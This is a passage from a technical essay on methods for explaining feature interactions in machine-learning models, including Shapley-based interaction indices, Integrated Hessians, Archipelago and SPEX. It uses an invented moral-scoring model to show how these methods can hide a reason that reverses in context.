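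*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach in a framework called GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features at once. In the paper's main example, x₁ has a slope of +3 when x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. A neural network trained on 500 such cases learned this pattern well, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was almost flat. GADGET found a single split, at x₃ = −0.003, which removed about 98% of the variation in the effect of x₁.

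GADGET can also sort Shapley values instead of individual curves. In the same example, the slopes were then only half as steep, because the Shapley value gives half of the interaction to x₃. Recalculating the values within each region, using only cases from that region as the background, restores the full slopes. In the invented model, with all four kinds of act equally common, enjoyment's Shapley value is 0.25 lower for enjoyed cruel acts than for unenjoyed ones. When the values are recalculated among cruel acts only, it is 1 lower.

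These methods can find only contexts recorded in the data. If cruelty is not a feature, no split can separate the cruel acts. Since the methods choose one split at a time, they can also miss a reversal that depends on a combination of features. Suppose enjoyment counts against an act when exactly one of two other facts is true, and each fact is independently true in half the cases. Splitting on either fact alone leaves every group as mixed as before, so a procedure that requires each split to bring an immediate improvement stops before finding the reversal. Like the marginal method, partial dependence can also include impossible combinations of features. GADGET can reduce this problem by instead using accumulated local effects, which average small changes among cases with similar values of the feature.

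### Important features with no direction

The usual global summary of SHAP ranks features by the average size of their Shapley values, ignoring the sign. This measures importance without letting positive and negative values cancel, but it doesn't show direction. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose reporting importance and direction separately. They select the features whose Shapley values have the largest average size and fit a weighted sum of these features to the model's outputs. The table lists each feature's importance next to its coefficient, with a confidence interval. It also gives the fidelity (the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the weighted sum reproduces) and a measure of how much the coefficients vary across resamples of the cases.

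Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can be important and still have a coefficient of zero. Their example uses a squared term, so high and low values both raise the output. Reversals can also produce this combination. If the interaction in the invented model is −4 and the four kinds of act are equally common, enjoyment has an importance of 0.5 and a coefficient of zero. An auditor who saw these two numbers would have good reason to look further, but could not tell from them whether curvature or an interaction was responsible.

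Results varied widely across seven real datasets. For a model of bicycle rentals, 36% of the selected features had a confidence interval that included zero, and the weighted sum reproduced only 40% of the variation. For a model of power-plant output, every selected feature had a clear direction, and the weighted sum reproduced 98% of the variation. For California house prices, the weighted sum reproduced about 78%, but the coefficients were unstable, so a fairly close fit did not guarantee reliable coefficients.

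Such a table does not show weaker reversals. With the invented model's actual interaction of −3, enjoyment has an importance of 0.375 and a coefficient of +0.5 before rescaling. In a sample of a few hundred acts, the confidence interval would exclude zero. The weighted sum would reproduce about 96% of the variation in the scores, because cruelty accounts for most of it. Every entry would suggest that the model always counts enjoyment in an act's favour, but it actually lowers the score of every cruel act that the agent enjoys.

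## Methods that report interactions

A summary with one number per feature has no separate term for the invented model's interaction of −3 between enjoyment and cruelty. Interaction methods add terms for sets of features, usually starting with pairs. They differ mainly in how large a set can have its own term and in how they assign the effects of the sets they leave out.

### One term for every subset

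The most complete method gives a term to every subset of the features. If v(S) is again the model's output when only the features in S are present, the term for S is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. These terms are known as Harsanyi dividends, after the game theorist John Harsanyi, or as the Möbius transform. For a pair, the formula takes the output with both features, subtracts the outputs with each one alone, and adds back the baseline output. For enjoyment and cruelty this gives −7 − 2 + 6 + 0 = −3. The +2, −6 and −3 of the invented model are therefore its Harsanyi dividends.

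The model's output for any combination of features is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets. Fumagalli and colleagues note that no other set of terms has this property, but that so many terms are hard to interpret. With *k* features there are 2^k subsets, and computing all their dividends takes 2^k runs of the model. Ten features need 1,024 runs. Fifty need about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take more than 35,000 years at a thousand runs per second. A single pair needs only four runs, so nearly all of the runs are for larger sets.

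Dividends also depend on the baseline. If the background is a population in which the four kinds of act are equally common, the terms for a cruel act that the agent enjoys are +0.25 for enjoyment, −3.75 for cruelty and −0.75 for the pair. The interaction term is then a quarter of its former size, even though the model is the same.

### Four ways to shorten the list

To keep the list short, an analyst chooses an order, which is the size of the largest set that gets its own term. An explanation of order 2 has terms for single features and pairs. Four well-known methods differ in how they handle the dividends of larger sets.

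All four methods keep three of the requirements that lead to the Shapley value. The first, linearity, now also applies to the terms for sets. Symmetry requires equal terms for features that the model treats alike, and the dummy requirement gives zero to every set containing a feature that never affects the output. The fourth requirement, efficiency, is that the whole list of terms be additive. For single features, only the Shapley value meets all four requirements. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that for interactions many different answers meet them, so each method needs a further principle to choose among them.

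The Shapley interaction index, the oldest of the four, does not satisfy efficiency. Its single-feature terms are ordinary Shapley values. Its term for a pair is the first feature's Shapley value when the second is always present, minus its Shapley value when the second is always absent. For enjoyment and cruelty, this is −1 − 2 = −3. The single-feature Shapley values already include this interaction, so adding the pair's term counts it twice.

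*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) restores efficiency. Each set smaller than the chosen order gets its own dividend. The dividend of each set larger than the chosen order is divided equally among its subsets of that size. In an explanation of order 2, a three-way interaction is therefore split among three pairs, and none of it goes to single features.

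*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) defines *n*-Shapley values, which start from the Shapley values and add one order of interaction at a time. The new top-order terms come from the Shapley interaction index, and a correction to the lower-order terms keeps the total right. At order 2, the correction subtracts half of each pair's term from the values of both features in the pair. Enjoyment goes from +0.5 to 0.5 + 1.5 = +2, and cruelty goes from −7.5 to −7.5 + 1.5 = −6.

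Faith-Shap, from Tsai and colleagues, extends the view of the Shapley value as a weighted least-squares fit. It uses the same weights, and the fit must still be exact for the baseline and the full case, but the fitted sum now includes a term for every set up to the chosen order. For the invented model, the four methods give these terms at order 2:

| | Enjoyment | Cruelty | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
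| **Shapley interaction index** | +0.5 | −7.5 | −3 | −10 |
| **Shapley-Taylor** | +2 | −6 | −3 | −7 |
| ***n*-Shapley values** | +2 | −6 | −3 | −7 |
| **Faith-Shap** | +2 | −6 | −3 | −7 |

The last three agree because the model has no interactions beyond pairs. Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that all three return the dividends if the chosen order is at least the size of the model's largest interaction and the analyst fills in absent features by the marginal method.

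These methods can disagree when the order is too low. Suppose that enjoyment counts against a cruel act only if the agent also planned it, so the −3 belongs to all three features together. Planning has no other effect. For a cruel, planned act that the agent enjoys, the score is still −7, and the explanations of order 2 are as follows.

| | Enjoyment | Cruelty | Planning | Each of the three pairs | Sum |
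|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shapley interaction index** | +1 | −7 | −1 | −1.5 | −11.5 |
| **Shapley-Taylor** | +2 | −6 | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| ***n*-Shapley values and Faith-Shap** | +2.5 | −5.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −7 |

Every row contains pair terms that correspond to nothing in the model, such as one for enjoyment and planning. The last row also gives planning a positive term of its own. When used to predict the model's output for simpler acts, the Shapley-Taylor terms are right for acts with one feature and wrong by 1 for acts with two. The terms in the last row are wrong by 0.5 for all of these acts, which gives a smaller total squared error.

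*n*-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give the same result here, but they differ once an interaction involves four features. For a pure four-way interaction, *n*-Shapley values assign each pair a third of the interaction's value, and Faith-Shap assigns each pair three tenths. The six pairs' shares add up to more than the whole interaction, so both methods offset the excess with negative terms for single features.

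Each method's supporters have examples in which a rival gives odd results. Tsai and colleagues describe 11 people who can do a job only if at least two take part. Each contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each person +0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which suggests that the pairs cooperate well. A person working alone produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor assigns the entire output of 5.5 to the pairs.

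Dhamdhere and colleagues use majority votes to criticize the Shapley interaction index. When three people decide by majority, the index gives every pair zero, even though no one can decide the vote alone. Shapley-Taylor gives each individual zero and each pair 1/3. But Faith-Shap and *n*-Shapley values have the same problem as the index in this example, since both give each person 1/3 and each pair zero, as if the three votes added up. None of these methods is best for every model, and even the sign of a pair's term can depend on the method. A report of an interaction should therefore name the method, the order and the baseline.

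### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs of features. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice: it attributes the output to the features, then treats each attribution as a function of the input and attributes that to the features as well. For two different features, the formula, as Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) write it in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, is

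IH(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + st(x − x′)) ds dt.

The second derivative is the rate at which one feature's slope changes as the other feature increases. In the invented model, f = 2p − 6c − 3pc, it is −3 everywhere. The factor st averages 1/4, so the term is −0.75. The method has one such term for each order of the two features, so the pair gets −1.5 in total. The method splits the other half of the interaction equally between the single features, which get +1.25 and −6.75 instead of +2 and −6. The total is still −7, and enjoyment's own term plus one pair term equals its integrated gradient, 1.25 − 0.75 = +0.5.

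Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage and show that applying the Shapley value twice also produces it. A reader who takes +1.25 as the effect of enjoyment alone is wrong about the simplest case in the table, a harmless act that the agent enjoys.

Integrated Hessians has the same difficulty with yes/no features as integrated gradients. If the interaction is −3p³c instead of −3pc, the four acts keep their scores but the pair's total changes from −1.5 to −1.125. The method also finds no interactions in networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, unless someone first replaces these units with smoother ones. ReLU networks consist of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

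Baniecki and colleagues propose a directional measure of how much one feature influences another's attribution. In the invented model, enjoyment's Shapley value is +2 if cruelty stays at its baseline and +0.5 otherwise, so the influence of cruelty on enjoyment is −1.5. But enjoyment also changes cruelty's Shapley value by −1.5, from −6 to −7.5. With Shapley values the two directions always match, so the measure can't show that cruelty is the modifier. Versions based on gradients can give unequal numbers. For x₁x₂², for example, one version gives twice as much influence in one direction as in the other, but only because x₂ is squared.

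### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, which detects interactions and attributes them in separate steps. To detect them, it measures each pair's interaction once with all the other features as they are in the case and once with all of them at the baseline. It then ranks the pairs by the average of the two squared results. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. If runs shared between pairs are counted once, the procedure takes 112 runs for 10 features and 2,552 for 50.

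The method next merges the selected pairs that overlap. If enjoyment interacts with cruelty and cruelty with planning, all three form one set. Finally, it scores each set by subtracting the baseline output from the output with only that set present. It scores each feature in no selected pair the same way.

For the invented model, detection finds the pair, and attribution gives it −7, the total effect of enjoyment and cruelty, including both main effects. Tsang and colleagues chose totals because they think people misread the non-additive part. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" each lower the score, but the second word lowers it less when the first is present, so their interaction is positive. A positive number beside "bad, awful" would probably confuse a reader, whereas the total is negative. However, the total could also be −7 if cruelty merely weakened the effect of enjoyment and had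 a larger effect of its own.

Two contexts can't cover every interaction. Tsang and colleagues assume that no interaction among more than three features requires some of them to be present and others to be at the baseline. This assumption is plausible if the baseline is a blank word, but less plausible for moral features, where the absence of consent or of a warning can matter as much as the presence of something else.

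### How to search long inputs

Software usually estimates these indices from a sample, as it does Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues counted the runs needed to bring the average squared error of the pair terms below 0.001. For film reviews shortened to 15 words, Faith-Shap needed about 890, Shapley-Taylor 2,780 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960, out of 32,768 possible combinations of words. For a bank's marketing data with 17 features, the same methods needed about 890, 7,370 and 10,420 respectively, out of 131,072 possible combinations of features. Part of the difference comes from the estimation technique, because Tsai and colleagues fitted Faith-Shap by regression and estimated the other two by adding features in random orders.

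*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) introduced a sampling method that estimates a family of interaction indices, along with the uncertainty of its estimates. It draws combinations of features at random, runs the model once on each, and uses every output to estimate every interaction. Each output gets a positive or negative weight that depends on how many of the interacting features are present.

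A simplified version for the invented model draws one of the four acts at random, each with probability 1/4. The estimate from a single draw is four times the act's score, with a plus sign if the act has both features or neither and a minus sign if it has exactly one. The four possible estimates are 0, −8, +24 and −28. Their average, −3, is correct, but each estimate alone is far off, so the sample has to be large. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) report in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the errors grow with the size of the model's outputs and with the size of the set.

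A method that uses sampling must also choose which sets of words to estimate interactions for, and a text of 100 words contains about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids listing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" form a double negative, and masking "never" alone turns the score from positive to negative. According to the paper, earlier interaction methods handled about 20 features, and SPEX handles about 1,000.

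SPEX treats the output as a sum of parity functions, one for each set of features, and looks for the few with large coefficients. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It masks words according to patterns that group the unknown coefficients, so that each measurement gives the sum of one group. If only a few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the measurements with shifted patterns. Each shift either reverses the sign of a large coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words belong to its set. The sequence of signs therefore identifies the set, and an error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, makes it readable despite small disturbances.
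3. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the remaining groups again, until it finds no more.
4. It uses the resulting sum in place of the model to calculate whatever interaction terms the user wants.

The last step matters because a parity coefficient differs from a dividend. For enjoyment and cruelty, multiplying the coefficient of −0.75 by 4 gives the interaction of −3.

The number of runs is about C × 2^b × t × log(*n*), where *n* is the number of features, C is the number of separate groupings, b sets the number of groups, and t is the number of errors the code can correct. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. Going from 100 features to 1,000 raises the number of runs by only 50%. But 100 features already require about 20,000 runs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which takes a lot of compute with a large language model.

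ProxySPEX reduces the number of model calls by assuming that when a set of features has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. For example, if a set of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it probably do as well. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 inputs from two tasks, rating film reviews and captioning images. For each set with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, over 80% did.

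The method masks random parts of the input, runs the model, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The method then extracts the parity coefficients from the trees, keeps the largest, and may refit them to the recorded outputs. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set of trees. Butler and colleagues report explanations as faithful as those of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Their tests used 2 to 8 times *n* log₂(*n*) runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. The inputs included film reviews of 256 to 512 words and sets of articles with 64 to 128 sentences.

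Some reversals violate the assumption behind ProxySPEX. In Keeling's bomb example, the pair of switches has a large coefficient, but neither switch has one alone. ProxySPEX's trees, like REPID and GADGET, choose one split at a time, so they can miss such a combination. The reversal of enjoyment is easier to find because cruelty has a large effect of its own, so the trees are likely to split on it.

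The most recent of these methods, ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, also trains trees as a stand-in for the model, but it then calculates the interaction terms directly from the ends of the trees' branches. ProxySPEX has to simplify deep trees because its extraction time can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth. ProxySHAP's direct calculation avoids this, and it skips any set whose features never occur together on one branch, since that set's interaction term must be zero.

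ProxySHAP can then correct for the difference between the trees and the model. It estimates the interactions in the trees' errors by sampling, much as SHAP-IQ does, and adds them to the terms from the trees. The correction is noisy, and for sets of up to *k* features its variance can grow as *n* to the power of *k* − 1, divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. They use 2,048 runs to explain one match between an image and a text, and also apply the method to inputs with thousands of features.

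### Models that display their interactions

Another approach is to build a model whose interactions are visible from the start. A generalized additive model is a sum of functions of one feature each, which one can plot as curves. Versions with pairwise terms add functions of two features:

f(x) = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A heat map or a small table can display each pair. The invented model already has this form. An auditor who has all the terms doesn't need to estimate anything, and the same terms explain every case.

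The terms are not unique, however. One could also write the invented model with +0.5 for enjoyment, −7.5 for cruelty and a pair table with +1.5 for acts that have exactly one of the features and 0 for the others. The four scores are the same, but the plotted effect of enjoyment is a quarter as large. Software must use a convention to choose between such versions, and readers should always look at a feature's pair tables along with its own curve.

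Restricting a model to pairs may make it less accurate. Bordt and von Luxburg compared standard models on four small data sets and found that additive models without interactions did fairly well, though some model with interactions was usually slightly better on the more complex data. They cite reports that pairwise terms close the gap on many tabular data sets. If a judgment depends on three features together, a model restricted to pairs will get some cases wrong, whereas an order-2 explanation of an unrestricted model will misdescribe the judgment without changing it. The approach also needs a manageable list of features. A 500-word review has 124,750 pairs of words, too many for a table of each pair to be useful.

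### Order, cost and readability

A higher order makes an explanation more exact but quickly makes it longer.

| | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs** | 45 | 1,225 |
| **Triples** | 120 | 19,600 |
| **All terms up to triples** | 175 | 20,875 |
| **All subsets** | 1,024 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

A person can look through 45 pairs, but hardly 1,225. The methods for long inputs reduce the computation needed to find large interactions, but even the 200 or so coefficients that ProxySPEX keeps are too many to take in at once. Users normally see only the largest few, so a reversal that changes the score by one point can easily be left out.

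Higher-order interactions are also harder to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well one can estimate an interaction when absent features take their values from background data. With up to a million background samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, the estimates included lower-order interactions that the function did not contain.

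A model with many interactions can still be easy to explain. One of the models with the most interactions in their comparison classifies a case by finding the most similar past cases and giving it the label most of them have. It has too many interactions to list, but showing those past cases explains any of its outputs.

An auditor who already suspects that two particular features interact can avoid most of these difficulties. With the rest of the case held fixed, four runs of the model are enough to measure each feature's effect in context and the interaction between them, however many other features there are.

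## Whether an interaction term identifies a reversed reason

An auditor who has measured the interaction can write out the invented model in full: +2 for enjoyment, −6 for cruelty and a further −3 when both are present. These numbers predict every score the model gives, but they fit two explanations of the judgment equally well. One is that cruelty turns enjoyment into a reason against the act. The other is that enjoyment always adds 2 but also makes cruelty worse by 3, so no reason changes sides.

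### The same −3 in both directions

An interaction is a difference between two differences, and it can be calculated starting from either feature. Cruelty changes the effect of enjoyment from +2 to −1, and enjoyment changes the effect of cruelty from −6 to −9. Both changes are −3, but the first reverses the effect of enjoyment, while the second only strengthens the effect of cruelty. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) objects that existing interaction methods assume symmetry and so miss unequal relations between features. For a pair of yes/no features, however, the symmetry follows from the arithmetic rather than from an assumption.

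Epidemiologists use a separate term, effect modification, when they want to single out one factor. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* illustrates the difference with nutrition and diabetes. Researchers studying interaction imagine changing nutrition in both childhood and adulthood, while those studying effect modification imagine changing only adult nutrition and compare people whose childhood nutrition differed. The researcher's question determines which factor is treated as the modifier, because the underlying statistical model is identical, as *Investigating effect modification between childhood maltreatment and genetic risk for cardiovascular disease* points out.

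Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, try to build direction into the scores by calculating how much one feature matters when another is present. In their example, "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", "surprisingly" has no influence on the model's output when "worst" is present, but "worst" still has influence when "surprisingly" is present. For the invented model, their formula gives −0.5 for enjoyment in the presence of cruelty and −4.5 for cruelty in the presence of enjoyment, which is half the in-context effect in each case. The two scores differ because cruelty matters more than enjoyment, so they don't show which feature modifies the other.

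Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, instead measure how much the presence of one word changes the contribution of another. In "you might not buy the ideas", they report that "might" influences "not" more strongly than "not" influences "might". But for two single words, their formula is again a difference between differences and gives the same value in either order, so it can't produce the unequal numbers they report.

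The most useful remedy is to list each feature's in-context effect (its main effect plus the interaction) beside the terms. An interaction of −3 weakens both features if their main effects are +5 and +4, and reverses both if they are +2 and +1. If the main effects are +2 for enjoyment and −6 for cruelty, it reverses only enjoyment. The list therefore shows which feature's effect has changed sign, but not which feature the −3 should be assigned to. If it is assigned to enjoyment, enjoyment contributes −1 and cruelty −6. If it is assigned to cruelty, cruelty contributes −9 and enjoyment +2. Someone who thinks that pleasure is always good, but that cruelty for fun is an especially bad kind of cruelty, could accept the second assignment. Enjoyment's in-context effect is negative under both assignments, but enjoyment reverses as a reason only under the first.

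### Starting from a different act

Recording harmlessness instead of cruelty changes enjoyment's main effect from +2 to −1. The designer could also record the absence of enjoyment instead of its presence, so there are four ways to describe the same scores.

| Features recorded | Main effect of the first | Main effect of the second | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enjoyed, cruel** | +2 | −6 | −3 |
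| **Enjoyed, harmless** | −1 | +6 | +3 |
| **Not enjoyed, cruel** | −2 | −9 | +3 |
| **Not enjoyed, harmless** | +1 | +9 | −3 |

From the second row, a reader might conclude that enjoyment counts against an act by default and that harmlessness redeems it. The usual advice to researchers who find a significant interaction is to ignore main effects or to read them as conditional on the other feature's value (Lorah, 2020, *Interpretation of main effects in the presence of non-significant interaction effects*).

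A pure modifier has no effect of its own, which is why *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* calls effect modification asymmetrical. Whether a factor meets this condition depends on the coding. In the stolen book example, theft alone changes nothing, so it looks like the modifier. But if the designer takes a borrowed book as the starting point and records "nobody borrowed it", theft has a main effect of −3, because it removes the 3 points for borrowing.

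Averaging over a population doesn't reveal a default valence either, because the average depends on how common cruel acts are. Vayrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that default reasons can't rest on how often a consideration counts a certain way, because that frequency depends on contingent facts about the world.

Mark Lance and Margaret Little identify the default by what a person has to understand first. McKeever and Ridge illustrate this idea with punishment. Someone who believes in retribution may treat the pain of a punishment as a reason for it, but this makes sense only to a person who knows that pain normally counts against an act. A person can see why pain is bad without understanding retribution. This asymmetry doesn't depend on how anyone codes the features, but it concerns people's grasp of reasons and doesn't show up in a model's scores.

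An auditor should therefore state the baseline and avoid calling a main effect a default. The in-context effects are safer to report because they are the same in every row of the table. Enjoyment adds 2 to a harmless act and subtracts 1 from a cruel one, and these effects would change only if the designer replaced enjoyment with a different fact, such as harmless enjoyment.

### Two words that repeat each other

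Interactions often arise without any reversal, as in the film review from Tsang and colleagues that contains both "bad" and "awful". In invented numbers, suppose "bad" alone scores −2, "awful" alone −3, both together −4 and neither 0. The interaction is

−4 − (−2) − (−3) + 0 = +1.

The interaction term is positive because "bad" and "awful" partly repeat each other. But adding "bad" to a text that contains "awful" still lowers the score by 1, and adding "awful" to one that contains "bad" lowers it by 2.

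Archipelago would report the pair's joint effect, −4. Joint effects are especially helpful when one word fully repeats the other. Masoomi and colleagues found that "awful" and "worst" each lost their influence when the other was present. If each word scores −3 alone and the pair also scores −3, both in-context effects are zero, as if the words had disabled each other. The joint effect of −3 shows that the words matter together. Reasons can overlap in the same way. Two witnesses who each prove a suspect's alibi are both good reasons to believe it, even though removing either one would change nothing.

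Since a joint effect doesn't reveal a reversal, the simplest solution for a single pair is to print all four scores.

Some interactions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people with neither of two risk factors, 2% of those with only the first, 3% of those with only the second and 6% of those with both. In percentage points, the interaction is +2. In ratios there is none, since one factor doubles the risk, the other triples it, and together they multiply it by six. But if enjoyment raises the score of a harmless act and lowers that of a cruel one, this reversal appears on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. So a change of sign is better evidence of context-dependence in the judgment than an interaction term, which may come from the choice of scale.

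### When a third fact restores the reason

At a comedy roast, performers insult a guest of honour who has agreed to it. The jokes may be cruel, but most people would probably prefer the performers to enjoy themselves. Suppose the invented model treats such cases this way, so that the target's agreement restores enjoyment's effect to +2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let agreement have no other effect. The formula becomes

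score = 2P − 6C − 3PC + 3PCA,

where A is 1 if the target agreed. A cruel act that the agent enjoys and the target agreed to scores −4.

An explanation of that act with no terms larger than pairs has to distribute the three-way term of +3 among smaller sets. A reader would infer the effect of enjoyment by adding up the terms that involve it.

| Act | Actual effect of enjoyment | Inferred from Shapley-Taylor | Inferred from *n*-Shapley or Faith-Shap |
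|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, no agreement** | +2 | +2 | +1.5 |
| **Cruel, no agreement** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cruel, with agreement** | +2 | +1 | +1.5 |

Every method makes cruelty appear merely to disable enjoyment when there is no agreement. The explanation omits both the reversal and the fact that agreement undoes it.

Testing a pair directly can also mislead an auditor who tests it in only one context. With agreement held fixed at "yes", the four scores for enjoyment and cruelty are 0, +2, −6 and −4, so there is no interaction. That is correct for the roast, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that enjoyment never reverses. Archipelago would use its two test contexts to find that the three features belong in one group, but it would then report their joint effect of −4 without showing how they combine.

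Eight runs of the model recover every term for three features. An auditor who doesn't know which third fact to suspect can test the pair-based explanation on cases it wasn't built to explain. For a cruel, enjoyed act without agreement, the Shapley-Taylor terms predict −6, but the model gives −7. Errors like this are a reason to include higher-order terms. Small errors on a sample don't guarantee that no further fact would matter, so it is better to choose some test cases by asking what could plausibly excuse or aggravate the act.

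### Rules that exclude other rules

Logicians have developed representations that make the direction of modification explicit. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) does this with default logic, which extends ordinary logic with rules that have exceptions. A default rule supports a conclusion from a premise unless something defeats the rule, and the premise is the reason. For example, Tweety's being a bird is a reason to conclude that Tweety can fly.

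*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) distinguishes two ways a reason can be defeated. In the first, a stronger reason supports the opposite conclusion. That Tweety is a bird is a reason to think Tweety can fly, but that Tweety is a penguin is a stronger reason to think Tweety can't. Weighing the two reasons describes this case well. But suppose the only evidence that Tweety is a bird is that Eric says so, and Rachael tells you that Eric is unreliable. Her statement removes Eric's from consideration without being evidence that Tweety isn't a bird. Nair and Horty call this undercutting. In Horty's system, the conclusion of a rule can be that another rule is excluded, or that one rule takes priority over another.

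The invented model's judgments could follow from four such rules:

1. If the agent enjoys the act, that favours it.
2. If the act is cruel, that counts against it.
3. If the act is cruel, exclude rule 1.
4. If the act is cruel and the agent enjoys it, that counts against it.

Unlike the interaction term of −3, rule 3 has a direction, because cruelty excludes the rule about enjoyment and nothing excludes the rule about cruelty. The roast needs one more rule, under which the target's agreement excludes rules 3 and 4 and so puts rule 1 back in force. This added rule is easier to understand than a three-way interaction term of +3.

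Exclusion only disables a reason, so the reversal depends on rule 4. That rule's premise is that the agent enjoys a cruel act, which is the fuller fact that atomists regard as the real reason. A holist could instead write one rule under which enjoyment favours an act and another under which enjoyment counts against it. Cruelty would exclude the first rule and harmlessness the second, so the same fact would be a reason on both sides. Default logic can express either theory of reasons, but it doesn't settle which is right.

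The verdicts also don't determine which rules to use. Nair and Horty imagine that Eric says Tweety is a bird and Susan, looking from the same distance, denies it. Learning that Eric has poor eyesight weakens his statement as a reason, while learning that Susan has excellent eyesight strengthens hers. Either fact could make Susan's statement the stronger reason. Similarly, one could replace rules 3 and 4 with a rule that enjoyment gives the rule about cruelty a higher priority, without changing the verdict on any of the four acts. The rules also rank reasons without giving them amounts, so they can't reproduce a score of −7 and could only supplement the numbers.

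### Modifier and modified

Some systems do contain rules like these. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, propose a design for a system that uses the same ranked moral principles to make its decisions and to explain them. Their example is a hospital robot choosing between answering a patient's call and recharging its battery. If a system like this applies a rule that excludes another, the direction of modification is a fact about how the system works, and anyone with access to the rules can check it.

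For a trained network, the evidence would have to come from inside it. Suppose researchers identified one internal signal for enjoyment's contribution to the score and another for cruelty's. They could then change the input to the part that computes enjoyment's contribution, so that a cruel act is represented there as harmless, and leave everything else alone. If cruelty modifies enjoyment, enjoyment's contribution should go from −1 back to +2, and the score of the cruel, enjoyed act should rise from −7 to −4. If enjoyment modifies cruelty instead, the score should stay at −7, because enjoyment was already contributing +2. Removing information about enjoyment from the part that computes cruelty's contribution should do the reverse, raising the score to −4 only if enjoyment modifies cruelty. This test requires the two contributions to exist separately in the network, which they may not.

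Outputs alone can provide weaker evidence about which feature is the modifier if there are more features to compare. If cruelty also cancels the credit that the model gives for skill, profit and popularity, a single rule about cruelty summarizes several interactions, while treating the other features as modifiers requires a separate rule for each. That is a good reason to call cruelty the modifier when explaining the model, but it doesn't prove that the model computes its scores that way.

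Enjoyment raises some of the model's scores and lowers others, however the model computes them. But there is a fact about which feature modifies the other only if the model processes the two differently. One program could check for cruelty and then set how enjoyment affects the score. Another could check for enjoyment and then set how much cruelty affects it. Both could return the same four scores. A third could look the scores up in a table, in which case neither feature would modify the other.

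## How interaction methods perform in tests

An auditor who relies on interaction terms needs to know whether the software estimated them correctly. Researchers check this in three ways. In a recovery test, they plant interactions in a known function and see whether a method finds them. In a prediction test, they delete parts of an input and see whether the explanation predicts the model's new output. In a repair test, they use the explanation to change the model and see whether it improves. Recovery tests often measure only the size of an interaction, and prediction tests hardly penalize a wrong sign on a small effect. A failed repair can expose a wrong diagnosis, but a repair can also succeed when the individual interaction estimates are poor.

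### Finding planted interactions

Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on four functions of 40 features, where every feature equals 1 in the case and −1 at the baseline. One function multiplies features in pairs. The other three contain all-or-nothing conditions, which add 1 if every feature in a set has its required value and subtract 1 otherwise. Most of these sets have 20 features. Each function also includes the sum of all 40 features. Each method ranked the 780 pairs of features by the strength of their interaction, and its score was the chance that a pair that interacts ranks above one that doesn't. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5.

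On the function with products, every method scored at least 0.94. On the other three functions, Archipelago scored 1.0, while the other methods, including Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index, scored between 0.48 and 0.56. The gap arises because two features in a 20-feature condition interact only when the other 18 have their required values. If each feature is equally likely to have either value, that happens in about one of every 262,000 random inputs. Archipelago tests for interactions at the case and the baseline, where the two features do interact. Tsang and colleagues chose the functions to suit these two contexts, so the result confirms that the method works as designed, but not that real models contain such conditions.

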